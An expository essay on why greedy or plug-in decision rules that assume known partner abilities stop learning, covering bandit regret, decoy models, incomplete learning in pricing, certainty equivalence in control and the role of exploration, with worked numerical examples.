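# Why decision rules that assume full information fail when partners' abilities must be discovered

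## What it means for a decision rule to assume full information

A decision rule is a procedure for turning what a decision maker knows into a choice. Many rules have been proven optimal, but the proof often assumes that the decision maker knows the true value of every quantity that matters, such as how often each member of a team succeeds at each kind of task. A rule that is optimal under that assumption is a *full-information rule*. A simple example is "Give each task to the partner with the highest success rate," which is optimal when the rates are known. Often nobody knows the rates until the partners have done some of the work.

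When the true values are unknown, the usual stopgap is a *plug-in rule*, which is a full-information rule that runs on current best estimates instead. Its behavior is best understood for *bandit problems*, in which someone chooses repeatedly among options with unknown average rewards and sees only the reward of the option chosen. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, dates the study of these problems to a 1933 paper by Thompson. In bandit problems, the plug-in rule is called the greedy algorithm. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, analyze a version that fits a model of the rewards to all the data so far and then chooses the option with the highest predicted reward.

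Research on teams has long made the same assumption. Chalkiadakis and Boutilier (2008), in *Sequential Decision Making in Repeated Coalition Formation under Uncertainty*, observed that most models of team formation treated partners' capabilities as known, or at least as something agents could learn by talking to each other. A *capability* here is what a partner can do, or how often it succeeds, as distinct from what it is doing now. *PANDA* (2026), a decentralized architecture for systems of many software agents, assembles teams with a matching function that returns 1 if an agent has a capability and 0 if it does not. Comparing text strings can be enough to compute this. The function cannot represent a partner that has the skill but succeeds with it one time in five. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) compares teams of language models that know which member is the expert with teams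 that have to work it out, and judges that most deployed systems are in the second situation.

### A worked example with two partners

Suppose a coordinator has 100 similar tasks to hand out, one at a time, to either of two partners. The coordinator knows from long experience that partner A succeeds at 60% of them. Partner B is new and is either strong, with a success rate of 90%, or weak, with a rate of 20%. The coordinator thinks B has a 0.4 probability of being strong and a 0.6 probability of being weak. This probability distribution over the facts the coordinator does not know is the coordinator's *belief*. Suppose also that the belief is sound, so that among many new partners like B, four in ten would be strong. After each task, the coordinator learns how the partner who did it performed, but nothing about the other partner.

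B's expected success rate is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.48. A coordinator who follows the plug-in rule compares 60% with 48% and gives the first task to A. A's result reveals nothing about B, so the comparison stays the same and A gets all 100 tasks, with an expected total of 60 successes. Other ways of reducing the belief to one number do no better. If the coordinator plugged in B's most probable type instead of the average, B's estimated rate would be 20% and A would still get all the work.

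Now suppose the coordinator gives B the first task. B succeeds with probability 0.48, and after a success the probability that B is strong rises to 0.4 × 0.9 / 0.48 = 0.75. B's expected rate becomes 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 72.5%, well above A's. After a failure the probability of a strong B drops to 0.04 / 0.52, or about 0.08, and the expected rate to about 25%. If the coordinator then commits to the better-looking partner for the other 99 tasks, the expected total is

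0.48 + 99 × (0.48 × 0.725 + 0.52 × 0.60) = 0.48 + 99 × 0.66 = 65.82.

Giving B that first task is *exploration*, which means choosing an action at least partly for what it will reveal. A *probe* is a single action taken to find out what a partner can do. This probe loses 0.12 of a success on the first task, the difference between A's 0.60 and B's 0.48, and gains 0.06 on every task after that. Over *n* tasks, the plug-in rule yields 0.6*n* successes and the probe yields 0.66*n* − 0.18. The two are equal at three tasks, and the probe is ahead from the fourth task on.

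The *value of information* is the expected gain in later decisions from learning something now. For the probe it is 99 × 0.06 = 5.94 successes, while the probe itself loses an expected 0.12 successes. The value of information can be no higher than what the coordinator would gain from knowing B's type before the first task. The coordinator would then give B all the work if B is strong and none if B is weak, for an expected total of 100 × (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.6) = 72, which makes perfect information worth 12 successes.

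Chalkiadakis and Boutilier give a formula for this kind of gain, which explains the 12. Learning about an option other than the current favorite has value only if that option turns out to be better, and the value is the difference between the two. Learning that B is weak is worth nothing, since A would have had the work anyway. Learning that B is strong is worth 0.30 per task and has probability 0.4, so the expected gain is 0.12 per task, or 12 over the hundred tasks. A coordinator can remain quite uncertain about a partner without losing anything, as long as no plausible answer would change who gets the work.

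Trying B twice before committing, instead of once, would raise the expected total to about 68.3. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) describes the general method, explore-then-commit, in which the learner samples the options evenly for a set number of rounds and then stays with the one that looks best. In the example, only B needs sampling because A's rate is already known.

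### Regret, and what counts as failing badly

*Regret* is the total reward lost compared with always taking the truly best action. If B is strong, a coordinator who always uses A loses 0.30 successes per task, or 30 over a hundred tasks and 300 over a thousand. If B is weak, the regret is zero. The average over the coordinator's belief, which Foster and Rakhlin call Bayesian regret, is 12 per hundred tasks, equal to the value of perfect information.

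If a rule learns, its regret per task should fall toward zero as it completes more tasks. Theorists call such regret sublinear, and Slivkins and colleagues use it to distinguish success from failure. *Linear regret* grows in proportion to time because the system keeps making the same mistake. The plug-in rule in the example has linear regret whenever B is strong, so a longer job does not lower its regret per task.

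The one-probe rule also has linear regret, at half the rate. It loses 0.06 per task on average because the first task can mislead the coordinator in two ways. With probability 0.12, a weak B succeeds on the first task and gets the other 99, at a loss of 0.40 each. With probability 0.04, a strong B fails on the first task and the coordinator goes back to A, at a loss of 0.30 each. If the coordinator kept updating after the commitment, it would see a weak B fail repeatedly and would usually switch back. Updating would not correct the second mistake, because B would get no more work and so produce no new results.

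A rule can fall short of the best possible total without failing badly. Every learner pays something for its education. The term "fail badly" is better kept for two outcomes. One is the loss that does not shrink with time. The other is a reversal, in which the better rule under full information becomes the worse one when the information is missing. The example contains a reversal as well:

| Rule | Expected successes in 100 tasks, B's type known | Expected successes in 100 tasks, B's type unknown |
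|---|---|---|
| Always use the partner with the higher estimated rate | 72.00 | 60.00 |
| Give B the first task, then commit to the partner with the higher estimated rate | 71.76 | 65.82 |

When the coordinator knows B's type, the probe is slightly wasteful because it gives a task to a weak B six times in ten and reveals nothing new. When the type is hidden, the same probe adds nearly six successes. A developer who compared the two rules in a simulator that gave both of them the true rates would therefore pick the wrong rule, even though the simulator's figures were correct.

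### Three causes of poor results

Poor results under uncertainty have several causes, and it pays to keep them apart because they call for different repairs.

The most familiar problem with assuming full information is noise in the estimates. In *The optimizer's curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that whoever picks the option with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased, because picking the highest estimate favors options whose errors happened to be positive. Suppose three options are all worth exactly zero, and each is estimated with an independent, normally distributed error of standard deviation one. The highest estimate will average about 0.85, although the chosen option is worth zero. Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian correction that combines each estimate with a prior expectation, which pulls high estimates down toward that expectation.

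The coordinator in the example has no error of this kind to correct. The figure of 48% for B is already a proper average over a sound belief, and the plug-in rule predicts 60 successes and on average yields 60, so no shortfall prompts the coordinator to reconsider. Foster and Rakhlin trace the greedy algorithm's failure to partial feedback, meaning that only the chosen option's reward is visible. They point out that if every round revealed the reward of every option, the greedy algorithm would amount to ordinary statistical fitting, which comes with a guarantee. Individual results would be as noisy as before, but a coordinator who could see how B would have done on each of A's tasks would soon recognize a strong B without running a probe.

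A wrong model is a different problem. If the coordinator had ruled out a strong B altogether, no run of successes could change that belief, because updating multiplies the prior probability and zero stays zero. Smaller errors also do damage. If the coordinator gave a strong B a probability of 0.1 instead of 0.4, a first success would raise B's expected rate only to about 43%, still below A's 60%. The coordinator would calculate that a single probe could not change the decision and so had no value. The wrong belief would then suppress the exploration that might have corrected it, so the causes can occur together.

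They can also occur apart. Chalkiadakis and Boutilier varied the belief separately in their experiments. Some agents began with a uniform prior over their partners' quality, and others with a misinformed prior that put a probability of 0.7 on a partner having some quality other than its real one. A fully informed group served as the benchmark. Theoretical work often assumes that the model is correct. Slivkins and colleagues require the true model of the rewards to be among those the algorithm considers, and they prove that the greedy algorithm can still have linear regret.

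This discussion concerns the failure to take the informative action, which remains even when the estimates are unbiased and the model is right. The coordinator who always picks A has made no arithmetic error and holds no false belief. Giving B a task looks 12 points worse than giving it to A, and for the current task it is worse. The benefit of choosing B comes in later tasks, which the plug-in rule does not take into account. More computing power or more data on A would not change the choice.

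### Why partners are a demanding case

The standard illustration of a bandit problem is a doctor choosing among treatments. Choosing among partners involves the same basic difficulty and some others. In 2010, Stone, Kaminka and colleagues set out the problem of *ad hoc teamwork* in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*. The term means cooperating with partners met for the first time, without prior agreement or joint training. The paper opens with a cyclist who has fallen and is badly hurt in a park in a foreign country. Several strangers run to help, but they do not all speak the same language, and nobody knows who has a phone, has first-aid training or can run fast.

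The abilities in that scene are hidden, and even with a common language, asking helps only as far as partners know their own abilities. Abilities also differ by task. The fastest runner may be no use with a bandage, and someone trained in first aid is the best person to examine the cyclist only until a doctor arrives. If skill at one kind of task doesn't predict skill at another, five partners and four kinds of task make twenty unknown rates. The coordinator in the worked example then faces the question about B separately for each kind of task, and has to recover any loss from a probe within tasks of that kind.

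A partner's abilities show only when someone works with that partner, and in Chalkiadakis and Boutilier's model an agent sees only the outcomes of its own team's work. Each outcome also depends on the combined abilities of all the team's members. If a crew builds a house badly, the result is evidence against the whole crew, and it takes further jobs with different crews to find out whether the bricklayer or the carpenter was at fault. Learning is easier in the A-and-B example because each result there belongs to one partner.

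Finally, a partner's performance, unlike a drug's, may change with how others treat it. Stone and colleagues describe a bandit problem in which a teacher and a learner take turns choosing among options. The teacher knows the average payoff of all three options and can choose any of them. The learner knows none of the payoffs and can choose only between the two worse options. Both players see every result, and the learner always takes whichever of its options has the best average so far, so it follows the plug-in rule. If the teacher keeps taking the best option, the pair collects the most it can on the teacher's turns, but the learner gets no information about its own two options from watching. By sometimes taking one of the worse options, the teacher gives up some payoff but may steer the learner to the better of its two. The learner's later performance therefore depends partly on what the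 teacher does now, and a fixed success rate like the one the coordinator assigned to B would misdescribe it.

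## How acting on the best estimate can stop a system from learning

The coordinator who gave every task to partner A lost out by never trying partner B. The greedy algorithm can settle permanently on a worse option even if it tries every option at least once and updates its estimates after every result.

### The greedy algorithm step by step

The algorithm starts from warm-up data, usually one or more trials of each option, and then repeats four steps:

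1. Estimate the average reward of every option from all the data so far.
2. Choose the option with the highest estimate.
3. Observe the reward of that option.
4. Add the result to the data and return to step 1.

In the simplest case, results for one option give no information about the others, and the estimate in step 1 is each option's average result so far. Each round then changes only the average of the option just chosen.

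Further results correct overestimates but not underestimates, as with the single probe of partner B, because the system stops trying an option that looks too weak. It tries that option again only if the current favorite's average falls below the option's mistakenly low average, which may never happen.

Suppose one partner succeeds at 90% of tasks and another at 60%. The coordinator knows neither rate, so it tries each partner once and then gives each task to the one with the higher average. With probability 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, the stronger partner fails its first task and the weaker one succeeds. Their averages are then 0 and 1, and the weaker partner gets the next task. Its average will drift toward 60% but can never fall to 0, because it includes one success, so the coordinator never uses the stronger partner again.

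A coordinator who gets stuck in this way loses 0.30 successes per task, or about 300 over 1,000 tasks. This happens in 6% of runs, so it adds 0.06 × 300 = 18 successes to the average loss. The average describes any one team's experience poorly, since no run loses 18 in this way.

The true probability of getting stuck is somewhat above 6%. Both partners fail their first trial with probability 0.04, which leaves them tied at 0. If the coordinator breaks ties at random, the weaker partner succeeds first in 40% of those cases and then keeps the work for the same reason as before, which adds 1.6 percentage points. A few more of the runs that get stuck begin with both partners succeeding.

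In a stuck run, the coordinator's estimate for the weaker partner becomes very accurate. Only the estimate for the stronger partner is bad, and it rests on a single trial. The greedy algorithm compares averages regardless of how many trials each is based on, so late in the job it compares an average of almost a thousand results with a single result.

### More warm-up trials, optimists and pessimists

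A coordinator can still get stuck with the weaker partner after a longer warm-up. If each partner gets ten trials, the stronger one has only a one-in-ten-billion chance of failing them all, but it has a 0.16% chance of succeeding at five or fewer, which leaves its average at or below 50%. The weaker partner, with a true rate of 60%, has a one-in-five chance of keeping its average above 50% at every point from its first task onward. The two events are independent, so the coordinator gets stuck in at least one run in about 3,000, which is about three million times as likely as the stronger partner failing all ten trials.

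In *Bandit Social Learning*, Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023) proved a general version of this argument for two options whose trials either succeed or fail. Their motivating case is online reviews. Customers arrive one at a time, read all the earlier reviews, buy the product with the better average and leave a review. No customer has a reason to try the lower-rated product for the benefit of later customers, so customers collectively follow the greedy algorithm even though nobody designed them to.

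Let *N* be the number of warm-up trials per option and Δ the difference between the two true success rates. The probability that nobody ever chooses the better option after the warm-up is at least of the order of

(1/√*N*) × e^(−*c*·*N*·Δ²),

where *c* is a constant that the proof does not pin down. The proof also requires both success rates to stay clear of 0 and 1. If Δ is small compared with 1/√*N*, the exponential factor hardly matters and the bound is of order 1/√*N*. Four times as many warm-up trials then only halve it. The older argument, in which every early trial of the better option has to fail, gives a bound that shrinks exponentially with *N*.

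For a larger Δ the exponential factor dominates, which is why ten trials help so much with the 90% and 60% partners. Trials help least when two partners are close in ability, but each wrong choice then loses little. With Δ below about 1/√*N*, the loss that the bound guarantees is at most of order 1/*N* per task. This is small after a long warm-up, but it keeps adding up for as long as the tasks continue.

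The proof uses the same two events as the ten-trial calculation: the better option's average falls below some threshold after the warm-up, and the worse option's average stays above a slightly higher threshold forever. Averages of *N* trials typically differ from the true rate by about 1/√*N*, so the first event is not unusual when the gap between the options is small. The probability of the second is roughly proportional to the distance between the worse option's true rate and its threshold, which is also about 1/√*N*. The events are independent because they concern different options, so their probabilities multiply.

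Banihashem and colleagues also let each chooser value an option above or below its average by up to √(*η*/*n*), where *n* is the number of times the option has been tried and *η* is a fixed number. An optimist uses the top of that range and a pessimist the bottom. Others may be optimistic about one option and pessimistic about another, or pick a value from the range at random.

For a fixed warm-up and a small gap, the lower bound on the failure probability shrinks exponentially as *η* grows. Mild optimism therefore reduces the risk, but the remaining risk does not depend on how many choosers follow, so regret is still linear. The exponential rate cannot be improved in general, because a matching upper bound holds when everyone is equally optimistic. To avoid linear regret, optimism has to grow with the logarithm of the number of rounds, as in a standard exploration algorithm.

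Pessimism gives no such protection. If the warm-up is long enough relative to the degree of pessimism, pessimists face the same lower bound as people who go by plain averages. But if even a small, constant share of choosers are optimists, they try the better option often enough to build up a record that everyone else can read. The bound on regret is then nearly as good as for a crowd of optimists, apart from a one-time addition that grows as the share of optimists falls.

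The paper simulates choices between two options with success rates of 55% and 45%, or 51% and 49%. Each setting had 1,000 runs of 1,000 rounds. A run counted as a failure from a given round on if every later choice was the worse option. Such failures were common, and less optimistic choosers failed more often.

Good prior beliefs do not remove the problem either. Suppose the choosers share a correct prior under which option 1's expected reward exceeds option 2's by *g*, and they always take the option with the higher expected reward given the data so far. Banihashem and colleagues prove that the probability that nobody ever tries option 2 is then at least *g*. For partners A and B, *g* was 0.12, so the theorem guarantees a probability of at least 12%, and the actual probability was 100%.

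Data can raise or lower the expected margin, but its average over all possible runs stays at *g*. Choosers first try option 2 only once the margin has fallen to zero or below, so runs in which they try it contribute nothing positive to the average. The runs in which they never try it must account for all of *g*, and since the margin can never exceed 1, the total probability of these runs must be at least *g*. This holds even when results for one option carry information about the other. Never trying option 2 is a loss only if it was better. The paper shows that this happens often enough to make average regret grow linearly whenever the two options have different expected rewards and the prior gives every combination of success rates a density above some positive minimum.

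### A seller who charges the wrong price

In the examples so far, the better option gives poor results at first by chance. In the next example, learning can stop without any bad luck after the start, and every sale confirms what the seller expects.

A seller believes that demand at price *p* is 8 − 0.5*p* units, but it is actually 20 − 2*p*. The seller's expected revenue is *p*(8 − 0.5*p*), which is highest at a price of 8, so the seller charges 8 and expects to sell 4 units. True demand at that price is 20 − 16 = 4, so the seller sells 4 units and earns 32, as expected. At a price of 5, the seller would have sold 10 units and earned 50.

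| Price | Sales the seller expects | Actual sales | Actual revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.5 | 10 | 50 |
| 7 | 4.5 | 6 | 42 |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 32 |
| 9 | 3.5 | 2 | 18 |

The seller would discover the error by charging any price except 8, but has no reason to charge any other price. *Structured Dynamic Pricing* (2023) uses the term "uninformative prices", which it credits to Broder and Rusmevichientong, for prices at which the demand curves of different candidate models cross. Such a price causes trouble when it is also the best price under some candidate model.

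Every price between 0 and 10, except 5, has a false demand line that recommends that price and correctly predicts sales there. Most lines through the point at price 8 and 4 sales would recommend some other price, but one such line can be constructed for each price. At price *p*, actual sales are 20 − 2*p*. The line with intercept 2(20 − 2*p*) and slope −(20 − 2*p*)/*p* predicts exactly those sales and puts the revenue peak at *p*. For a price of 6, this line is 16 − (4/3)*p*, and a seller who uses it expects 8 sales, gets 8 and earns 48. At 5, the construction gives the true line. A seller who keeps refitting a line to noisy sales data can therefore settle on any of a range of wrong prices.

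Pricing researchers call this outcome *incomplete learning* and the plug-in rule "myopic" or "certainty equivalent" pricing. *Risk-Sensitive Learning and Pricing for Demand Response* (2016) describes the cause for an electricity company that pays customers to use less electricity. The company treats its latest estimates as correct and ignores how today's price will affect its ability to estimate demand later. Its prices may then produce information too slowly, and its estimates may converge to wrong values.

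Economists identified the problem early. *Dynamic Pricing under Finite Space Demand Uncertainty* (2012) traces the link between pricing and bandit problems to work by Rothschild in 1974. McLennan later showed that learning can remain incomplete even when the seller can choose any price in a continuous range. In this work, even the policy with the highest average payoff given the seller's prior can leave learning incomplete, so incomplete learning does not prove that a decision rule is bad. A seller may have compared the cost of another experiment with its likely return and decided to stop, whereas the plug-in rule stops without making that comparison. *Dynamic Pricing under Finite Space Demand Uncertainty* adds that a seller faces one actual market, not an average over possible markets, and may prefer a policy that learns in every case even if its average payoff is lower.

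In 1982 Lai and Robbins proved a related result for a controller that repeatedly refits a model by least squares and acts on the latest fit. Contrary to an earlier conjecture by Anderson and Taylor, the controller's settings can drift to the edge of their allowed range and stay there, so nearly all the data it collects describe the same setting.

*Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010; final version 2012) reduces the problem to its simplest version. The seller knows that one of two demand models is true, but not which one, and each customer either buys or does not. A seller who always charges the best price under the current belief learns only as a by-product of selling.

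In the two-model setting, a seller can get stuck without being sure of anything false. Suppose the true line is still 20 − 2*p* and the alternative is 11 − 0.5*p*. The lines cross at a price of 6, where both predict 8 sales. If the seller gives the true line a probability of 5/9, expected demand is 16 − (4/3)*p*, and the best price under that belief is 6. Sales at 6 don't help distinguish the lines, so the belief stays at 5/9 and the price stays at 6. The seller already considers the true line more likely but never collects the evidence that would confirm it. A belief close to 5/9 leads to a price close to 6, where the seller learns very little from each sale, so a seller who starts near that belief can also struggle to learn which line is true.

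In *Simultaneously Learning and Optimizing Using CVP*, den Boer and Zwart (2014) argue that the plug-in rule puts too much weight on immediate revenue and too little on collecting information, and they show that the seller may never learn the best price. They propose charging the plug-in price unless it falls within a "taboo interval" around the average of past prices, which slowly shrinks as data accumulate. Under such a rule, the seller who has been charging 8 might have to charge 7.5. The seller would then expect 4.25 sales but get 5, which would be some evidence against the false line.

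Simulations show the same contrast. *An Online Learning Approach to Buying and Selling Demand Response* (2017) modeled a company that buys reductions in electricity use from its customers and resells them in advance. Under the plug-in policy, prices quickly settled at a fixed value that was, on average, far from the best one, and regret grew in proportion to time. A version that made small random changes to the price kept learning, and its estimates converged to the true values.

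Bids can stop a system from learning, just as prices can. *Learning to bid and bundle* (2026) describes this problem for an online retailer that buys advertising. A bid of zero brings in no clicks, so a retailer that concludes advertising is not worth buying gets no further evidence about how customers respond to it. This is easier to fix than the pricing problem because any positive bid is informative. The plug-in rule also did well in the study as long as changes in stock and remaining time kept switching the bids on and off.

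### Decoys and self-identifiability

The false demand line 8 − 0.5*p* correctly predicts demand at the price that would be best if the line were true. Slivkins and colleagues call a false model of this kind a *decoy*, and they prove that the greedy algorithm fails in exactly those problems that have one.

Their basic setting has *K* options and a finite list of candidate reward functions, each of which assigns an average reward to every option. For simplicity, each candidate has a single best option. The true function *f*\* is on the list, but the decision maker does not know which one it is. Observed rewards include random noise. In each round, the greedy algorithm finds the candidate with the smallest sum of squared errors on the data so far and chooses that candidate's best option.

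Let *a*\* be the truly best option. A decoy is a candidate *f*′ whose own best option, *a*′, satisfies

*f*′(*a*′) = *f*\*(*a*′) < *f*\*(*a*\*).

The equality means that taking the recommended option never contradicts the decoy. The inequality means that the recommendation is wrong.

A suboptimal option is *self-identifiable* if learning its exact average reward is enough to show that it is not the best. This means that every candidate function that gives the option its true average reward ranks some other option higher. A problem is self-identifiable if all its suboptimal options are, or equivalently, if the true function has no decoy on the list.

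Partners A and B illustrate both cases. A succeeds at 60% of tasks, and B at either 90% or 20%. If B is strong, "B is weak" is a decoy, because choosing A is best under that hypothesis, which also gives the correct 60% success rate for A. If B is weak, there is no decoy, because the only suboptimal option is B, and learning that B's rate is 20% shows that A is better. The coordinator has the same information in both cases, so it cannot tell which one applies.

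Additional knowledge can remove a decoy. In the earlier example of the 90% and 60% partners, suppose the coordinator knew that the two rates add up to 150%. After enough work by the weaker partner showed its rate to be 60%, the coordinator would infer that the other's rate is 90% and switch. Slivkins and colleagues give two options whose rates have a known total as a simple case in which the greedy algorithm works.

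The theorem has two halves. If the problem is self-identifiable, the greedy algorithm's regret grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of time, whatever the warm-up data. If a decoy exists and the warm-up consists of one trial of each option, then with some positive probability *q* the algorithm chooses the decoy's option in every later round. Expected regret after *m* such rounds is therefore at least

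*m* × *q* × (*f*\*(*a*\*) − *f*\*(*a*′)),

which is linear.

To see why the first half holds, suppose the algorithm keeps taking a suboptimal option. The average result for that option approaches its true value. Because the list of candidates is finite, every candidate that is wrong about the option's reward is wrong by at least some fixed amount. Once the average is accurate enough relative to that amount, all of these candidates fit the data worse than the truth does, so the best-fitting candidate must be right about the option. By self-identifiability, that candidate ranks another option higher, so the algorithm switches. The algorithm therefore takes each suboptimal option only a limited number of times.

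The proof of the second half constructs the bad luck from two conditions. The single warm-up trial of every option other than *a*′ must give a reward close to the value the decoy assigns to that option, and the average reward of *a*′ must stay close to its true value forever, which is also its value under the decoy. While both conditions hold, the decoy fits the data better than any other candidate, so the algorithm takes *a*′ and collects more evidence for it. The conditions are independent because they concern different options, and each has positive probability.

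Self-identifiability also makes a problem easy for almost any other method. Slivkins and colleagues show that, under this condition, every algorithm achieves sublinear regret if it avoids options once the data have determined their rewards and shown them to be suboptimal. The greedy algorithm's success under this theorem is therefore due to the structure of the problem.

If the decision maker observes more than rewards, such as sales of each product or the steps that led to an outcome, a decoy must also predict the same distribution for those observations. Richer feedback can therefore eliminate a decoy even if the decision maker acts no differently. For a coordinator, a record of how each member performed might rule out a false account that perfectly matches the team's overall results.

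### Which problems contain decoys

Even a good model of how the options relate to each other often does not rule out decoys. Slivkins and colleagues studied several standard reward structures, in versions with finitely many options and reward values. They found that the greedy algorithm fails for almost all instances of four of them: linear, Lipschitz, polynomial and quadratic.

Suppose a team can use or drop each of two working practices, and its score is the sum of their effects. Using the first adds 0.6 and dropping it subtracts 0.6, while for the second the figure is 0.2. The best choice is to use both, for a score of 0.8. Now suppose the greedy algorithm wrongly estimates the first practice at 0.2 and the second at −0.2. It chooses to use the first and drop the second, with a predicted score of 0.4. The true score of that combination is 0.6 − 0.2, which is also 0.4, so the result doesn't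 expose the error. A single combination gives only one equation for two unknown values. Trying a second could expose the error, because each practice has the same effect in every combination, but the greedy algorithm may never try another.

In a Lipschitz structure, similar options have similar rewards. For example, partners with similar backgrounds have success rates that differ by only a limited amount. Almost any inferior option can then be the best option under some decoy. The decoy keeps that option's true reward and gives the other options lower rewards, which fall as fast as the similarity rule allows as the options become less similar to it. The decoy is false, but it is consistent with everything the decision maker knows about the structure.

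Polynomial and quadratic structures describe rewards that follow a curve along a single scale, such as a price or a dose. The decoys in those proofs are milder because they move the peak of the curve by only one step on the grid of possible choices, so the loss per round can be very small when the grid is fine. "Fails for almost all instances" means that regret is linear in almost all of them, but the losses need not be large. A curve can also have much worse decoys. In the pricing example, the seller gives up 18 of a possible 50 in every period. The results are more mixed when circumstances vary from round to round, and with linear rewards, enough variety can remove the decoys.

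Real models often have adjustable parameters and so contain infinitely many candidates. Slivkins and colleagues have a partial result for such models when the number of options is finite. It requires that all functions close enough to the decoy also be candidates. The algorithm's estimate may then keep moving from one candidate to another forever while the recommended option stays the same, so changing estimates don't show that the system is still learning anything useful.

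The theorem is less useful for estimating how often failures happen. It gives only a lower bound, *q*, on the probability of failure, and *q* falls exponentially with the number of options divided by the square of the smallest difference between candidates. With five options and a smallest difference of 0.1, that ratio is 500, and e^(−500) has more than 200 zeros after the decimal point. The real probability can be far higher, but a developer cannot use the theorem to argue that a particular system is likely to fail within its working life, and linear regret with so small a slope could be harmless in practice.

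By the theorem's standard, the greedy algorithm succeeds only if its regret is sublinear however long the warm-up lasts, so a single warm-up length that leads to linear regret counts as a failure. In the basic setting, the proof of failure uses exactly one trial per option. It does not show how quickly the risk declines with more warm-up data, such as fifty trials per option. Banihashem and colleagues answer that question with the 1/√*N* bound for options that reveal nothing about each other. No comparably precise answer is known for most structured problems, and Slivkins and colleagues list stronger guarantees of this kind among the open problems.

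## When deliberate exploration is needed and what common exploration rules miss

The greedy algorithm works when the problem contains no decoy. It can also work when circumstances keep producing varied data, which makes deliberate exploration unnecessary. In one classic problem from control theory, acting on the best estimate is optimal because no action reveals more than any other.

### Certainty equivalence and dual control

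Suppose a controller keeps a room near a target temperature. Let *x* be the room's current deviation from the target and *u* the heating or cooling that the controller applies. The next deviation is

*x*′ = *ax* + *bu* + *w*,

where *w* is a random disturbance with mean zero and variance σ². The controller knows *a* and *b* and wants the square of the next deviation to be small on average. Its thermometer is noisy, so it has only an estimate *x̂* of the current deviation, with error variance *V*. The expected squared deviation is then

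(*ax̂* + *bu*)² + *a*²*V* + σ².

Only the first term depends on *u*, so a controller that treats *x̂* as the true value chooses the same *u* as one that accounts for the uncertainty. Control theorists call this property *certainty equivalence*. It also holds over many periods and when the objective penalizes effort, as long as the dynamics are linear, the objective is quadratic and the noise is additive. Under these conditions, an action shifts the temperature by a known amount without changing the uncertainty about it, so exploration has no value.

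The property is fragile. *Optimality of certainty equivalence in expected value problems for uncertain linear systems* (2014) proves that, when actions have hard limits, the plug-in controller is still optimal over a one-step horizon, but it extends this result to longer horizons only for part of the state space.

It also fails when the controller does not know what its own actions do. Suppose the controller can now measure *x* exactly but is unsure of *b*, the strength of the heating and cooling. If its belief about *b* has mean *b̂* and variance *V_b*, the expected squared deviation becomes

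(*ax* + *b̂u*)² + *V_b u*² + σ².

The action now multiplies the uncertainty. Suppose *a* is 1, the room is 10 degrees too warm, and *b* is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability. The plug-in controller treats *b* as its average, 1, and applies *u* = −10. Ignoring the disturbance, its expected squared deviation is 25. A more cautious *u* = −8 lowers this to 20, so the plug-in controller overreacts even if only the next step matters.

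When later steps matter too, larger actions can be useful because their effects are easier to distinguish from the disturbance, which gives the controller more information about *b*. If the room is already at its target, the plug-in and cautious controllers both do nothing, so the next temperature gives them no information about *b*. A controller that plans ahead might still heat the room briefly so that it can respond more accurately to the next cold spell.

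The Soviet control theorist Alexander Feldbaum gave the first general statement of this conflict in 1960, under the name *dual control*. A controller must use the same actions to steer the system and to learn about it. Feldbaum showed that dynamic programming can in principle find the optimal balance by working backward from the last period and computing the best action for every possible state and belief. There are usually far too many beliefs for this, so practical dual controllers use approximations, and some simply inject a probing signal into the system.

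### When a little noise is enough

A crude probing signal can be nearly as good as the optimal balance. Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, studied the many-dimensional version of the room problem with unknown dynamics. The controller estimates the matrices that correspond to *a* and *b*, computes the control law that would be optimal if the estimates were exact, and applies it to the real system.

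If the estimates are off by at most *ε*, and *ε* is small enough, the extra cost of this plug-in controller is at most a constant times *ε*². The error is squared because the cost curve is flat near its minimum, so a slightly wrong control law costs almost the same as the best one. Estimation error typically shrinks like 1/√*N* with *N* observations, so the extra cost shrinks like 1/*N*. For an earlier controller, which Dean and colleagues designed to be robust to errors in the model, the bound on extra cost is proportional to *ε*.

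Mania and colleagues point out that the plug-in controller needs a much smaller error than the robust one before anyone can guarantee that it keeps the system stable. When uncertainty is moderate, the robust controller is safer, and Dean and colleagues saw the same pattern in their experiments.

The estimates still have to come from somewhere, and this is where the noise comes in. Suppose the controller adds random noise of variance *s*² to its actions for *T* steps. The noise costs about *s*² per step, or *Ts*² in total. It also brings the estimation error down to roughly 1/(*s*√*T*), so the plug-in controller loses about 1/(*s*²*T*) per step from its remaining errors, or 1/*s*² over the whole run. The sum

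1/*s*² + *Ts*²

is smallest when *s*² is about 1/√*T*, and regret is then of order √*T*. The same calculation for the robust controller gives *T*^(2/3). Over a million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, this is 1,000 against 10,000. Mania and colleagues note that √*T* is close to the best possible rate. Simchowitz and Foster (2020), in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR*, arrive at the conclusion in their title, where LQR stands for the linear quadratic regulator, the control problem described here.

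These results show that exploration can be very simple when actions vary continuously and a small deviation loses little and is informative. They do not show that a plug-in rule can work without exploration. The seller in the pricing example is in a similar position, since charging 5.50 instead of the best price of 5 reduces revenue by only 0.50, from 50 to 49.50. A coordinator choosing between partners A and B cannot make such a small deviation, because B either gets the task or does not. Each task given to a weak B lowers the expected number of successes by 0.40.

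### Exploration that comes free

Sometimes tasks vary enough that a decision maker explores without trying to. Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026), in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, review the main positive results for the greedy algorithm, most of which concern problems where the decision maker sees some features of each task before choosing. If rewards are linear in those features and the features vary enough from task to task, the greedy algorithm's regret is near the best possible. A partner who looks weak overall may still look like the best choice for an unusually short or technical task, and the result then improves the estimates of that partner's performance on all other tasks. The greedy algorithm never chooses a partner whose estimate is lowest for every task, so that partner's estimates don't improve.

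A large supply of good options also helps. According to the same review, the greedy algorithm has sublinear regret in several settings with very many near-optimal options. Suppose 30 of 100 partners succeed at 90% of tasks and the rest at 60%, and each has had one trial. About 27 of the strong partners will have a perfect record. When a weak partner with a perfect record first fails, the coordinator switches to another partner with a perfect record, and many of those are strong. The coordinator needs to keep only one strong partner, so it can do well even if it wrongly gives up on many others.

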